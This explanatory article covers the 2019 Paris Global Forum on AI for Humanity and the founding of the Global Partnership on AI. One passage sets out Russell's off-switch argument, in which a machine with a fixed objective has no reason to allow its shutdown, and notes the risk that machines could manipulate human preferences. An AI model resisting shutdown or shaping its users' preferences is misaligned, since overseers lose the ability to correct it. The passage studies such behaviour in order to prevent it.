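# The Global Forum on AI for Humanity (Paris, 2019) and the origins of the Global Partnership on AI

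## What did Canada and France propose before the Forum?

The Global Forum on AI for Humanity (GFAIH) was a conference on artificial intelligence held at the Institut de France in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2019. It was part of France's presidency of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, and President Emmanuel Macron was its patron. According to DFKI's *Responsible development of KI* (2019), a press release from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, researchers from computing, engineering, the humanities and the social sciences met there with people from business and politics to discuss the ethics, security and legal treatment of AI. Since 2018, France and Canada had been trying to found an international body of experts on AI, which they first called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) and, from August 2019, the Global Partnership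 on AI (GPAI). By that autumn the body had a name and some political support but no programme of work, so France called the Forum to have experts help develop one.

### The climate panel as a model

French officials described what they wanted as an "IPCC of AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was created in 1988. The IPCC has 195 member governments, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Environment and Water's *About IPCC*. Any member state of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization can join. The panel does no research of its own. Volunteer experts read the thousands of papers that climate scientists publish each year and summarize what is known about the causes of climate change, its effects, and the ways to slow it or adapt to it.

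The IPCC is unusual in the part governments play at the end of each assessment. Each assessment report has a short Summary for Policymakers, which its authors draft and a plenary session then approves line by line, as the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains. Governments "accept" the full report without going through its wording with the scientists. The IPCC (2024) defines acceptance as signifying that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) argues that approving the summaries makes member states active participants and gives them ownership of the content. A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later.

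An "IPCC of AI" in the strict sense would need a published literature to assess, independent authors to assess it, and governments willing to endorse the result. Canada and France never promised all three. The statement, mandate, draft declaration and fact sheet they issued between June 2018 and May 2019 contain neither the IPCC's name nor a procedure for governments to approve findings. The comparison came from Macron's speeches, French strategy papers and the press.

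### Why France wanted such a body

Macron presented France's national AI strategy at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018. The Forum later borrowed its English title, "AI for Humanity". The strategy drew on a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, written after more than 300 interviews with experts. The French government's press kit *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (November 2018) put the cost at €1.5 billion of public money over the presidential term and stated the aim of making France a champion in a field that the US and China dominated. The priorities it listed included an "IPCC of AI", an independent source of world expertise that could inform democratic debate and monitor ethical questions.

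France had both economic and ethical motives from the start. Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the national AI strategy across ministries, described them to a parliamentary committee in September 2019 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle*, 2019). One main objective was to make sure that the economic value of AI ended up in France. The other was for Europe to assert its own ethical model, as Pailhès saw AI as subject to very political influences from Asia and very commercial ones from North America. He also compared France's €1.5 billion with a press estimate of about $13.5 billion over three years for the Chinese government. France was not going to outspend its rivals, and helping to found an international body was a comparatively cheap way to gain influence. Pailhès did not make that argument himself, but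 he said he wanted Paris to play a leading role.

Macron had been making a similar case in public. In March 2018, Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) summarised an interview in which he presented his investments as France's entry into a "winner takes all" race with the US and China, and warned that AI could endanger democracy. In November, Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, contrasted a Californian internet, run by powerful, unelected private companies, with a Chinese internet, in which the state drove both innovation and control. He asked for a new path between them, with governments, companies and civil society writing the rules together. Geist (2019), a Canadian participant, reports in *The Global Forum on AI for Humanity* that the French government was still describing its approach as a "third way" when the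 Forum met.

Canada had its own reasons. It held the G7 presidency in 2018 and had launched a $125-million national strategy to attract and train AI researchers. Pailhès told the committee that Canada also wanted Montreal to be known for AI.

### From study group to panel, 2018

On 7 June 2018, shortly before that year's G7 summit in Canada, Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced a joint text that their ministers Frédérique Vidal and Navdeep Bains had signed. In the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, the two governments called for an "international study group" that could become a global point of reference for understanding and sharing research results on AI.

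The group was to consist of government experts and recognised experts from science, industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent office. It was to work independently and analyse the "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" needed to understand AI and the consequences of its use. This wording is nearly the same as the IPCC's description of its own subject matter, and is the closest the joint texts come to naming the IPCC as the model. Canada and France did not specify how a group with government experts at its core would stay independent of governments. A task force was to report by the end of the year with recommendations on scope, governance and implementation.

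Before that deadline, on 12 November 2018, Macron spoke at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on how the internet should be run. He promised to use France's coming G7 presidency to lead the creation of an equivalent of the IPCC for AI. He wanted it to have the full support of the OECD (a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), especially on innovation, and of UNESCO on ethics.

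In the same speech, Macron said he would invite prominent AI specialists to meet at the end of the first half of 2019 to lay the basis for what he called "this scientific network". The Forum probably grew out of this plan, but Macron did not name the meeting or give a venue, and the date he gave was about four months before the Forum took place. A member of his government first announced the Forum's name and dates in May 2019.

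The study group became a panel on 6 December 2018, when Trudeau, Bains and France's secretary of state for digital affairs announced a mandate for the IPAI at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal. WIRED's *Canada, France Plan Global Panel to Study the Effects of AI* described it as a counterpart to the IPCC and reported that the two governments thought the panel was needed to rein in unethical uses of AI and limit economic disruption such as job losses.

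The mandate, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published, was broader and looser than the comparison with the IPCC suggests. The panel would produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members", which is consistent with the IPCC, where member governments also agree on the topics of special reports. But the panel would also set up working groups, share information, follow the AI work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations, identify gaps in that work and help coordinate it. Its mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", which goes well beyond assessing evidence and presupposes that adoption is desirable.

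To cover the field, the panel was to consider AI from six perspectives:

- progress in science and technology
- changes in the economy
- human rights
- society and collective life
- geopolitics
- the diversity of cultures

The mandate also contained eight themes for the panel's activities, offered only as illustrations. Five months later a shorter list of report topics appeared in the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a draft fact sheet on the panel's organisation. The two lists line up closely:

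| Theme in the December 2018 mandate | Nearest report topic in the May 2019 fact sheet |
|---|---|
| Data collection and access | Data and privacy |
| Data control and privacy | Data and privacy |
| Trust in AI | Trust in AI |
| Acceptance and adoption of AI | Use and adoption of AI |
| Future of work | Future of work |
| Governance, laws and justice | Governance, law and justice |
| Responsible AI and human rights | AI and human rights |
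| Equity, responsibility and public good | None |

A rough agenda existed almost a year before the Forum. Its themes are broad enough to fit nearly any conference on AI and society, so any resemblance to the Forum's programme would be weak evidence of influence in either direction. Neither list includes military AI, although Pailhès put defence at around €400 million of France's AI budget.

### The draft declaration of May 2019

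France took over the G7 presidency in 2019, and the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 15 May was the next chance to recruit partners. On 16 May, Bains and Cédric O, by then France's secretary of state for digital affairs, published a draft founding text for discussion. The French government's *Déclaration du groupe international d’experts en intelligence artificielle* shows that the panel had a different name in French, *groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, or G2IA.

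Under the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), participants would commit themselves to ten shared values, and would apply them in their own development and use of AI:

1. a human-centric and ethical approach, grounded in human rights
2. a multistakeholder approach, in which scientists, companies, civil society and international organisations take part alongside governments
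3. innovation, growth and well-being
4. sustainable development, in line with the United Nations' 2030 Agenda
5. diversity and inclusion, with most attention to vulnerable and marginalised people
6. transparency and openness, including investment in open datasets, open models and open source software
7. trust and accountability, through data protection, digital security and sound ethical frameworks
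8. democratic values and institutions, among them the rule of law, the free market and freedom of the press
9. narrower digital divides, especially for developing countries and for women and girls
10. international scientific collaboration

The drafters acknowledged that some of these values could conflict and left participants to set priorities "as appropriate". They also provided for a review of the declaration and the governance structure within three years of the launch.

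The plan differed most from the IPCC in its commitment to democratic values. A state can sit on the climate panel whatever its form of government, which is a large part of why the panel's findings carry weight in negotiations among all countries. A government that would not endorse a free press and free markets could hardly have signed this declaration. That fits the French hope for a path distinct from China's, but it made a truly global panel unlikely.

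Under the plan in the fact sheet, a yearly high-level meeting would set the strategic direction. A steering committee, with seats for states, industry, scientists and civil society, would meet two or three times a year and oversee the panel together with the participating countries. An independent secretariat would handle administration. Working groups, on topics such as governance, innovation and development, would do the expert work, along with a yearly conference called the "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary", which would produce a report. Governments would "consider and advance" the panel's observations and conclusions, which would commit them to the findings much less than approving a summary line by line.

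In the G7's *Chair's Summary* of the ministers' meeting, France recorded expressions of interest from Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union. The US, Australia and Chile took part in the meeting but were not on the list, which left the US as the only G7 member outside the project. The "sherpas", the officials who prepare G7 summits for their leaders, were to continue talks until the summit in Biarritz in August.

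In their joint press release, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (Government of Canada, 2019), Bains and O promised without qualification that the panel would be formally launched at Biarritz. O also announced that France would host a "Global Forum on AI for Humanity" in Paris on 29 and 30 October to inform the panel's possible priority areas of work. The Forum was thus planned as the first large gathering around an existing body, two months after its launch.

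In the Canadian version of that release, O calls for an international "platform", while in the French government's version, *Canada and France work with international community to support the responsible use* (2019), he calls for international "expertise". The difference may be only a translator's choice, but a platform for cooperation is not the same as a source of expert judgement. The proposal had contained both since June 2018.

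### A new name at Biarritz

The promised launch did not happen. On 26 August 2019 the G7 leaders, together with those of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa, issued the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation*. In one paragraph they acknowledged "the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative proposed by Canada and France", along with other related initiatives, which they did not name. They named no founding members, gave no launch date and did not explain the new name. They welcomed the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI but did not mention UNESCO, which Macron had wanted to handle the ethical side.

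The new name dropped the word "panel". The leaders were already using the new name at Biarritz, two months before the Forum opened, so it did not come out of the Forum. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020), a news article about American dislike of the plan, reported the change in January 2020.

Accounts differ on how much support the proposal won at Biarritz. Pailhès told the parliamentary committee a month later that the summit had produced an agreement to create the "IPCC of AI", with backing from G7 members and an understanding between Canada and the OECD. The leaders' published text was more reserved, acknowledging the initiative without committing anyone to join it. Pailhès may well have known of undertakings that were left out of the text, and getting all seven governments, including the American one, to mention the project at all was some progress after May.

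Because of the delay, the Forum would now meet before the launch, while the partners were still deciding what form the body would take. Pailhès described the Forum to the committee as both a diplomatic initiative and a meeting of scientists, whose discussions should inform a programme of work for 2020 in close cooperation with Canada.

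## Who organised the Forum, and who took part?

The Forum was a French state event run by researchers. President Macron gave it his *haut patronage*, or formal backing, according to ActuIA's *Le Global Forum on AI for Humanity se tient cette semaine*, published that week. Malik Ghallab, one of the two organisers, said in an interview during the event, CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, that the Forum was also Macron's idea. He said Macron had announced the plan a year earlier, partly to inform the work of a future international organisation on AI. Ghallab was probably referring to Macron's UNESCO speech of November 2018.

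### The organisers

Two public research bodies did most of the organising: Inria, France's national institute for computer science, and the CNRS, a much larger research centre that covers all disciplines. In its December newsletter, the Programme National de Recherche en IA (2019), the research part of the national AI strategy, credits both with assembling the Forum's international programme committee. The Computer Vision Center's *Dr. Alicia Fornés and Dr. Dimosthenis Karatzas, invited speakers*, a notice from a Spanish institute, instead names the national programme as organiser and Inria as coordinator. The two accounts largely agree, because Macron had put Inria in charge of the programme, which took up half of the strategy's budget, as Pailhès wrote in an earlier issue of the newsletter.

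Bertrand Braunschweig of Inria and Ghallab of the CNRS co-chaired the committee. Braunschweig had stepped down as director of Inria's Saclay centre, near Paris, to run the national programme, as he explained in another newsletter of the Programme National de Recherche en IA. Ghallab had led a robotics laboratory in Toulouse and was also active in planning GPAI, according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019). The Forum was there to advise GPAI, so the leadership of the two overlapped.

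The participants met in the conference centre of the Institut de France, the seat of the French Academy of Sciences and four other academies. In May, Cédric O had announced a two-day event for 29 and 30 October. The final programme lasted three days, with five workshops on Monday 28 October and eight plenary sessions over the next two days. According to the KDD Lab, an Italian research group, the curator Emily Spratt also put together an art exhibition, "Beyond AI Art".

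ActuIA listed the themes and chairs of seven of the eight plenary sessions. The eighth was probably on international collaboration and the setting up of GPAI, which appears in the organisers' newsletter but not in ActuIA's list. All twelve listed chairs were members of the programme committee, which also planned the debates. Five of the seven sessions had two chairs, and in each case the two worked in different countries.

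### Attendance and access

The attendance figures differ. A month before the Forum, Pailhès told the Assemblée nationale hearing to expect 300 top scientists. During the event, Ghallab reported nearly 450 participants from 24 countries and nearly 150 speakers. The December newsletter gave about 400 participants and more than 150 speakers. Ghallab's figure may be for registrations and the newsletter's for people who turned up, in which case the newsletter's is the better guide to attendance.

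On either count, about a third of the people at the Forum were on the programme. The workshops help explain why there were so many speakers. EUR ArTeC's *Rethinking cultural and ethical issues in AI* (2019), the programme for one of the five workshops, lists 15 speakers, four chairs and four moderators for a single day. If the other four workshops were of similar size, about half of the Forum's speakers appeared on the Monday.

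According to Ghallab, most participants were academics, and the rest came from industry, civil society and government bodies. Participants came from more countries than the programme committee did. For instance, the Computer Vision Center names six researchers from Spain who took part, but no committee member worked in Spain.

It is less clear who could attend. Geist, who was there, described the Forum as "by-invitation". Luis de Miranda, an invited participant, told a reader of his Crealectics blog post, *Global Forum on AI for Humanity*, that he believed the event was closed to the public. Yet the programme for the workshop on culture and ethics advertised "free registration" on the Forum's website, though this may only have meant that there was no fee. Most likely, the plenaries were for invited guests, while at least one workshop accepted registrations from outside. The organisers later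 put recordings of the plenaries online for anyone to watch.

### The programme committee

Braunschweig and Ghallab (2021), in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity*, the book that came out of the Forum, list 35 committee members with their institutions. Grouped by the country of the institution, they divide as follows:

| Country | Members | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| France | 8 | Raja Chatila (Sorbonne University) |
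| Canada | 6 | Joëlle Pineau (McGill University and Facebook) |
| United States | 4 | Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University), Kate Crawford (AI Now Institute and Microsoft) |
| Germany | 4 | Bernhard Schölkopf (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and ETH Zurich in Switzerland) |
| Japan | 4 | Junichi Tsujii (National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology) |
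| Italy | 3 | Michela Milano (University of Bologna) |
| Sweden | 1 | Virginia Dignum (Umeå University) |
| United Kingdom | 1 | Sylvie Delacroix (University of Birmingham and Alan Turing Institute) |
| Finland | 1 | Pekka Ala-Pietilä (Huhtamaki) |
| Netherlands | 1 | Holger Hoos (Leiden University) |
| Australia | 1 | Genevieve Bell (Australian National University) |
| South Korea | 1 | Hyun Seung Yang (Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology) |

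The group was scientifically strong. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, Pineau was one of the heads of Facebook's AI research, and Schölkopf is among the best-known researchers in machine learning. The group also included philosophers, lawyers and a specialist in literature. About half of the members were women.

The committee was geographically narrow. Thirty of its 35 members worked in G7 countries, including 14 in France or Canada, the two sponsors. None worked in China, India, Africa or Latin America. The table shows where members worked, not where they came from (Li, for example, was born in China), but a researcher at Stanford does not bring experience of Chinese institutions to the committee.

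China's absence from the committee is the easiest to explain, given the democratic values in the draft declaration of May 2019. India's absence is harder to explain, because its government had expressed interest in the panel that same month. India, Chile and South Africa had also joined the G7 leaders at Biarritz in the text that acknowledged GPAI, but none of the three had anyone on the committee.

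Canada and France had promised a body that would narrow digital divides, especially for developing countries, but the people who chose the Forum's topics and chaired its debates all worked in rich ones. They were better placed to judge the state of the technology than its effects on, say, employment in Nigeria or Bangladesh. Ghallab told Science|Business that other countries would be able to join as the French and Canadian core developed its plan. That is a normal way to start an organisation, but countries that join late usually find much of the agenda already settled.

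### Geist's criticism

Geist made a similar complaint about the Forum as a whole, writing that it had "neglected to invite the globe". He said the crowd was overwhelmingly European and North American and that, apart from the Japanese speakers, no speaker was based in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Céline Castets-Renard, a professor, commented under his article that she had decided not to attend for this reason.

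He was slightly too harsh, at least if he meant to include the workshops. The workshop on culture and ethics listed speakers from Argentina and Singapore, and a South Korean philosopher chaired one of its round tables. It was a joint project of CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, which may be why it drew on a wider range of countries. But three people at an event that its own programme describes as "peripheral to the Forum" do not change the general picture much, and the workshop had nobody from Africa.

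Geist also criticised the gender balance on stage, where a panel of seven men came straight after a session on bias in AI. In that session, Crawford had spoken about how few women worked in the large companies' laboratories. Going by ActuIA's running order, the all-male panel was on the next challenges in core AI technology. The first question from the audience was about the lack of women, and the panellists mentioned a woman who had been unable to come. The committee was so evenly divided between men and women that the organisers had clearly thought about the problem, so the lapse looks more like carelessness than indifference.

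His last objection was that the large technology companies were almost absent. He counted panellists from Thales and Siemens, plus two speakers with links to Facebook and Microsoft laboratories. He also thought non-governmental organisations were under-represented. The absence of the companies does not fit well with the draft declaration, which had promised companies and civil society a place alongside governments, though some people would call their absence an advantage in a meeting about public policy.

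### Ministers and future members

Alongside the panels, participants heard speeches by Cédric O and Frédérique Vidal, the research minister who had signed the first joint text with Canada in 2018. On the Tuesday evening, Macron gave a dinner at the Élysée Palace for the members of the programme committee, according to a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notice about Schölkopf's invitation. Tsujii also attended, according to NaCTeM's *Prof Tsujii attends dinner with Presdent Macron at Global Forum* (2019). DFKI describes a meeting between Macron and the organisers at the Élysée, probably the same occasion, and reports that he took up suggestions from the experts. The dinner gave the experts access to Macron the night before his speech, though he must have settled its main announcements earlier.

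Ghallab said in his interview that the future members of GPAI were due to meet during the Forum, and that representatives of the G7 countries and some other partners were still negotiating how the body would work. It is unclear how many governments were seriously engaged by then. Three weeks later, Science|Business reported that the talks had mainly involved French and Canadian officials. Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice minister for innovation policy, told its reporter that his government was not yet taking part because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment". Japan had, however, expressed interest in May, and four Japanese researchers sat on the programme committee.

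### Macron's closing speech

Macron closed the Forum on 30 October with a speech on France's AI strategy and the part Europe should play in developing "trustworthy AI". The term came from guidelines that an expert group had written for the European Commission earlier that year, under which AI should be lawful, ethical and technically robust. Three of the Forum's session chairs, Chatila, Dignum and Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, belonged to that group.

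Macron said, in remarks quoted by Science|Business, that it was impossible to leave the field to private companies or to governments "that don't share our common values". GPAI would instead bring in researchers, and technology companies willing to handle AI responsibly, to debate the main issues and if possible reach a consensus. DFKI reports that he also stressed human-centred systems and the need for countries to cooperate even while they compete.

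Pailhès had also made an economic case for trust at the parliamentary hearing in September. He argued that if Europe makes and enforces rules about data, people will believe their data are safe and share them more readily, whereas they will be suspicious of a market without rules. He admitted that people who say they worry about privacy still hand over their data all the time in return for free services. He also expected a struggle in Brussels between the wish to set a European standard and the fear of making European companies less competitive. Macron treated the two aims as compatible. Macron (2020), in *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, told GPAI's first summit a year later that innovation and trust were impossible without each other.

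Geist described a more combative speech, writing that Macron took numerous opportunities to attack global technology companies and the researchers who work for them. Pineau and Crawford, who were both on the programme committee, worked at Facebook and Microsoft respectively. French policy was friendlier to these companies than Macron's tone suggested. Pailhès had told parliament that the government would rather see Google and Facebook hire French researchers in Paris than lose those researchers to California or London.

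Much of what Macron announced was domestic. He made training the first priority for the next stage of the French strategy, with these measures, according to the December newsletter:

- a public education programme to train 1% of the population in AI, on the model of Finland
- another doubling of the number of master's programmes in AI, which had already doubled within a few years
- a new bachelor's degree in AI
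- support for workers who want to retrain in the field
- a quality label for French AI courses, which France hoped to extend to the rest of Europe

One per cent of the French population was about 670,000 people, so the first target implied short courses for the general public rather than specialist training. The measures also filled a gap, as Pailhès had conceded in September that the government had no complete plan for AI training and that its work on continuing education was still at the diagnosis stage.

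The main news for GPAI was about the offices that would support it. Macron announced a French centre of expertise that Inria would run. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a repost of the June 2020 launch statement, credits him with announcing the whole arrangement at the Forum, with centres in Paris and Montreal and a secretariat at the OECD. In the weeks after the speech, however, the December newsletter mentioned only the French centre, and Science|Business described the rest as a plan still under negotiation. Macron may well have named all three offices on 30 October, but at that point he could commit only to the Paris centre.

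Inria, which coordinated France's AI research and helped to organise the Forum, was also chosen to support GPAI, the body the Forum was advising. Macron called for more such forums, and Geist understood that Canada would host the next one in 2020. Ghallab expected GPAI's annual plenary to replace the Forum.

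## What did the Forum discuss, and what did it produce?

According to the announcement on the KDD Lab's website, the participants came to Paris to reach a common understanding of AI, discuss studies and "social experiments" that could shape research agendas, and consider initiatives for GPAI. The last was the hardest because it required many people to agree on something specific.

### Sessions and workshops

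Four plenary sessions took place on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday. The table follows ActuIA's list for every session except the last.

| Session | Chairs | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum | How can people test, certify and audit AI in critical uses such as health and transport? |
| Data governance | Sylvie Delacroix, Joëlle Pineau | What rules should apply to personal and aggregated data, and how can anyone enforce them? |
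| Future of work | Yuko Harayama, Michela Milano | How will AI change jobs and the economy, and should governments act early? |
| Delegating decisions to machines | Rebecca Finlay, Hideaki Takeda | When does a digital assistant extend people's abilities, and when does it alienate them? |
| Human values and bias | Françoise Soulié-Fogelman | How can developers avoid reproducing the inequalities in their data? |
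| Core research challenges | Junichi Tsujii | How can programs learn from less data, and robots cope with real situations? |
| Global challenges | Jocelyn Maclure, Stuart Russell | What can AI do for education, health, the environment and science? |
| International cooperation | Not in ActuIA's list | How should countries work together on AI? |

Canada and France had already listed most of these themes in 2018 and 2019. The committee mainly added core research and the delegation of decisions, as one would expect from a group with so many AI researchers.

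Four of the five Monday workshops led to chapters in the Forum's book. Andreas Dengel of the German centre DFKI chaired one on how people and machines can create, learn and adapt together. Another covered AI in the humanities and social sciences, and a third covered AI Commons, a non-profit project to pool data, algorithms and computing power for socially useful work.

The fourth was the workshop on culture and ethics that CIFAR ran with UNESCO's commission COMEST. EUR ArTeC's programme lists round tables on facial recognition, programming ethics into cars and weapons, cultural diversity, and gender. At least two speakers discussed autonomous weapons, a subject missing from the Canadian and French lists. Chatila gave a talk called "Can machines make ethical decisions?" and later answered no in the book, arguing that ethics depends on a human capacity to deliberate and act freely. In his view,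 a computer only selects from options that its programmers have set, directly or indirectly, so people should not hand it ethical decisions with critical consequences.

That book, which Braunschweig and Ghallab edited, is the fullest record of the Forum, but it is not a transcript. The organisers and moderators of the debates wrote most of its 15 chapters. The editors dated their preface December 2020, more than a year after the Forum, and they discuss a pandemic that began after the participants met. The chapters are therefore better evidence of what their authors thought in 2020 than of what the participants said or accepted in 2019.

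### Russell's case for uncertain machines

In *Trustworthy AI*, Dignum, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) each wrote one section of the chapter on the first session. Russell's section, on "beneficial AI", contains the most ambitious argument in the book.

Russell starts from how researchers have always built AI. A person supplies an objective, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. A game-playing program maximises its chance of winning, for example, and a learning algorithm minimises its errors. Russell calls this the "standard model" and considers it a mistake, because people cannot write down everything they care about. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and forgot about his food and his family. If an objective leaves something out, nothing makes the machine protect it, and a more capable machine will do more damage pursuing the same faulty objective.

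Russell's main real-world example is social media. Companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks or engagement, soon noticed the corrosive effects, and then found them very hard to undo. Those algorithms were simple and represented a person as little more than a sequence of clicks, and Russell expects more intelligent ones to cause worse harm.

He proposes to build machines on three principles instead:

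1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its main source of information about them is human behaviour.

Researchers have turned these principles into a mathematical model called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, θ. The human's preferences determine θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its value, so it does well only if it finds out what the human wants.

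A small example shows why uncertainty makes such a robot safer. Suppose it is considering a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. But if the robot announces the plan and leaves the off switch within reach, the owner will stop a bad plan and allow a good one, which is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). The robot does best by letting the owner decide. More generally, if *u* is the value of the plan and the owner knows it, then

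E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of deferring to the owner, and the right side is the value of the robot's best choice on its own. The two sides are equal when the robot is sure whether the plan is good, and it then gains nothing by leaving the switch alone. A machine with a fixed objective is always in that position. Under reasonable assumptions, according to Russell, robots in assistance games will also ask permission before taking risks and disturb the world as little as possible.

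Russell's diagnosis is convincing, but his remedy is at an early stage, and "provably beneficial" is still a strong phrase for it. The proofs apply to a model, and the example works only because the owner knows what is good for him and acts on it. Russell concedes that real people do neither reliably. They also disagree with one another, so a machine that serves many of them must trade some preferences off against others, a problem moral philosophers have not solved in millennia. The most worrying problem he leaves open is that preferences change, so a machine whose task is to satisfy people could learn to make them easier to satisfy. He also admits researchers would have to rebuild many branches of AI, from search to reinforcement learning, to work with uncertain objectives.

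Karen Yeung, the legal scholar who wrote the section on human rights, calls AI ethics an "empty vessel" that companies can fill with whatever they like, and she does not trust them to judge their own conduct. She would use human rights law as the standard, with an independent regulator to enforce it. One of her reasons is that courts have long experience of settling conflicts between rights, whereas the draft declaration of May 2019 offered no method for doing so between its values.

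### Data trusts

The session on data governance produced a more practical proposal. *Democratising the Digital Revolution* (Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery, 2020) begins with an imbalance of power between companies and the people whose data they hold. Data about millions of people are worth a great deal, but each person's data are worth very little, so a company has no need to bargain with any one of them.

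Being able to refuse consent does little to protect people in practice, because they cannot know what they are agreeing to. Binns and colleagues examined nearly a million phone apps in 2018 and found that most contained third-party trackers and one in five could share data with more than twenty outside parties. European data protection law gives people rights over their data, but its drafters were mainly thinking of single decisions with large effects, such as a refusal of credit. Much of the harm now comes from many small decisions that add up.

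The authors take their solution from nineteenth-century Britain, where only people with property could vote. Some who could not afford land on their own formed land societies, bought a plot together and divided it up, so that each member qualified. A data trust would pool rights over data in a similar way:

1. Members place their data rights, such as the right to move or erase their data, in the trust.
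2. A trustee exercises those rights for all of them and negotiates with whoever wants to use the data.
3. Trust law binds the trustee to undivided loyalty to the members.
4. Members who dislike the trust's policy move to another one.

The third step distinguishes a trust from a data cooperative or an ordinary contract, neither of which carries the same duty. The trust does not have to store data itself. One trust might share data generously for medical research while another refused nearly all requests, and people could choose between them based on how much risk they were willing to take.

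Data trusts would first require a change in European law, which allows people to hand over their data rights only in limited circumstances, and professional training for trustees, much like that of doctors and lawyers. Attracting enough members is probably the greatest difficulty, because a trust has bargaining power only if losing its members would hurt a company. The paper concedes that few people know enough about data use to join without encouragement, and suggests public measures like those that get people to save for a pension.

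Pineau held a post at Facebook, so it is to her credit that she co-wrote a plan to strengthen users against companies of that kind. A British government review had already recommended data trusts in 2017, before the Forum, but the idea did reach GPAI. ML@CL, a machine learning group in Cambridge that worked with Delacroix on data trusts, says on its *Data Trusts Initiative* page that it helped plan a GPAI project on them.

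### Knowledge as well as data

Speakers in the session on global challenges covered health, education, the environment and science. Maclure and Russell (2021) drew on these talks in *AI for Humanity* to argue that neither of the two main traditions in AI could solve such problems alone. In one, experts write down what they know as rules or models, and in the other, a program finds patterns in large amounts of data.

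Their best example is a patient in intensive care. Dozens of sensors produce unreliable readings, staff write notes at irregular intervals, and every patient has had different tests. A program without knowledge of anatomy, infection or how drugs move through the body is unlikely to make sense of this data, however many records it has processed. Learning programs could be fragile even on simpler tasks. One that recognised skin cancer could change its diagnosis completely if someone rotated the photograph by a few degrees.

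The alternative is a "digital twin", a model of the patient's body. Physiologists have been building such models from thousands of equations since the 1960s, but a general model is of little use until doctors adjust it to the individual patient, which takes data. Building a good one would be expensive, but the work could benefit all 8 billion people because human bodies are much the same everywhere.

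The examples from science are more mixed. Maclure and Russell imagine a program that could check each new experiment against a store of everything known about a subject such as the molecular biology of the cell. That would require explicit knowledge. But they also describe the discovery of halicin, a possible antibiotic that worked in mice. Researchers trained a neural network on molecules with known effects and used it to predict the antibacterial activity of more than 100 million others. That discovery relied mostly on learning from data, even if people chose the problem and tested the result.

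The argument has held up least well on education. Maclure and Russell wanted automated tutors that could reason about a subject and talk fluently with a pupil, and they thought deep learning did not connect usefully with the knowledge that reasoning requires. Language models, trained mainly on data, can now do much of both. Maclure and Russell expected the field to move back from purely data-driven methods, but so far it has not moved far. They did make an exception for human-level general AI, and many current systems use calculators, databases and proof checkers, so a looser kind of hybrid has arguably won.

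### Existing forums or new ones

The book's final chapter, *A Framework for Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence and its Governance* (2021), is in tension with the Forum's purpose. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a member of the programme committee who may also have chaired the eighth session, wrote it with the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. They advise governments to work through existing organisations by default, because AI is spreading quickly and new bodies take time and money to set up.

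They would allow a new body only after a thorough survey of the existing ones, and in two main cases: when no organisation has a mandate for the problem and getting one would take too long, or when the existing organisations are too slow, inefficient or closed to deal with it.

The paper mentions GPAI as an example of a new initiative but does not apply its test to GPAI, and it is not obvious that GPAI would pass. By the time of the Forum, the OECD had its own group of AI experts and had adopted principles on AI, and UNESCO had published a preliminary study of AI ethics. In GPAI's favour, the plan to put its secretariat at the OECD made it only partly a new organisation. Its supporters could also have argued that a body driven by scientists would be quicker than one run by diplomats, though this had not been shown.

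Other advice in the chapter suits GPAI better. Ala-Pietilä and Smuha think that like-minded countries should go ahead without waiting for everyone, as long as others can join later. They also see some value in overlapping organisations, which look at the same problem from different angles and can learn from one another by exchanging observers. But they want people whom AI may harm to have a say, and they warn that richer countries still dominate most discussions of AI's values. Geist had made much the same complaint about the Forum.

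### How much attention went to loss of control?

Of the eight plenary sessions, one was about bias and one was about work. Privacy came up in the sessions on trustworthy AI and data, and again in a workshop round table. No plenary session was about losing control of advanced AI to the point where people could no longer correct or stop it. The closest was the session on delegating decisions, which focused on how a digital assistant could hand a task back to its user when necessary.

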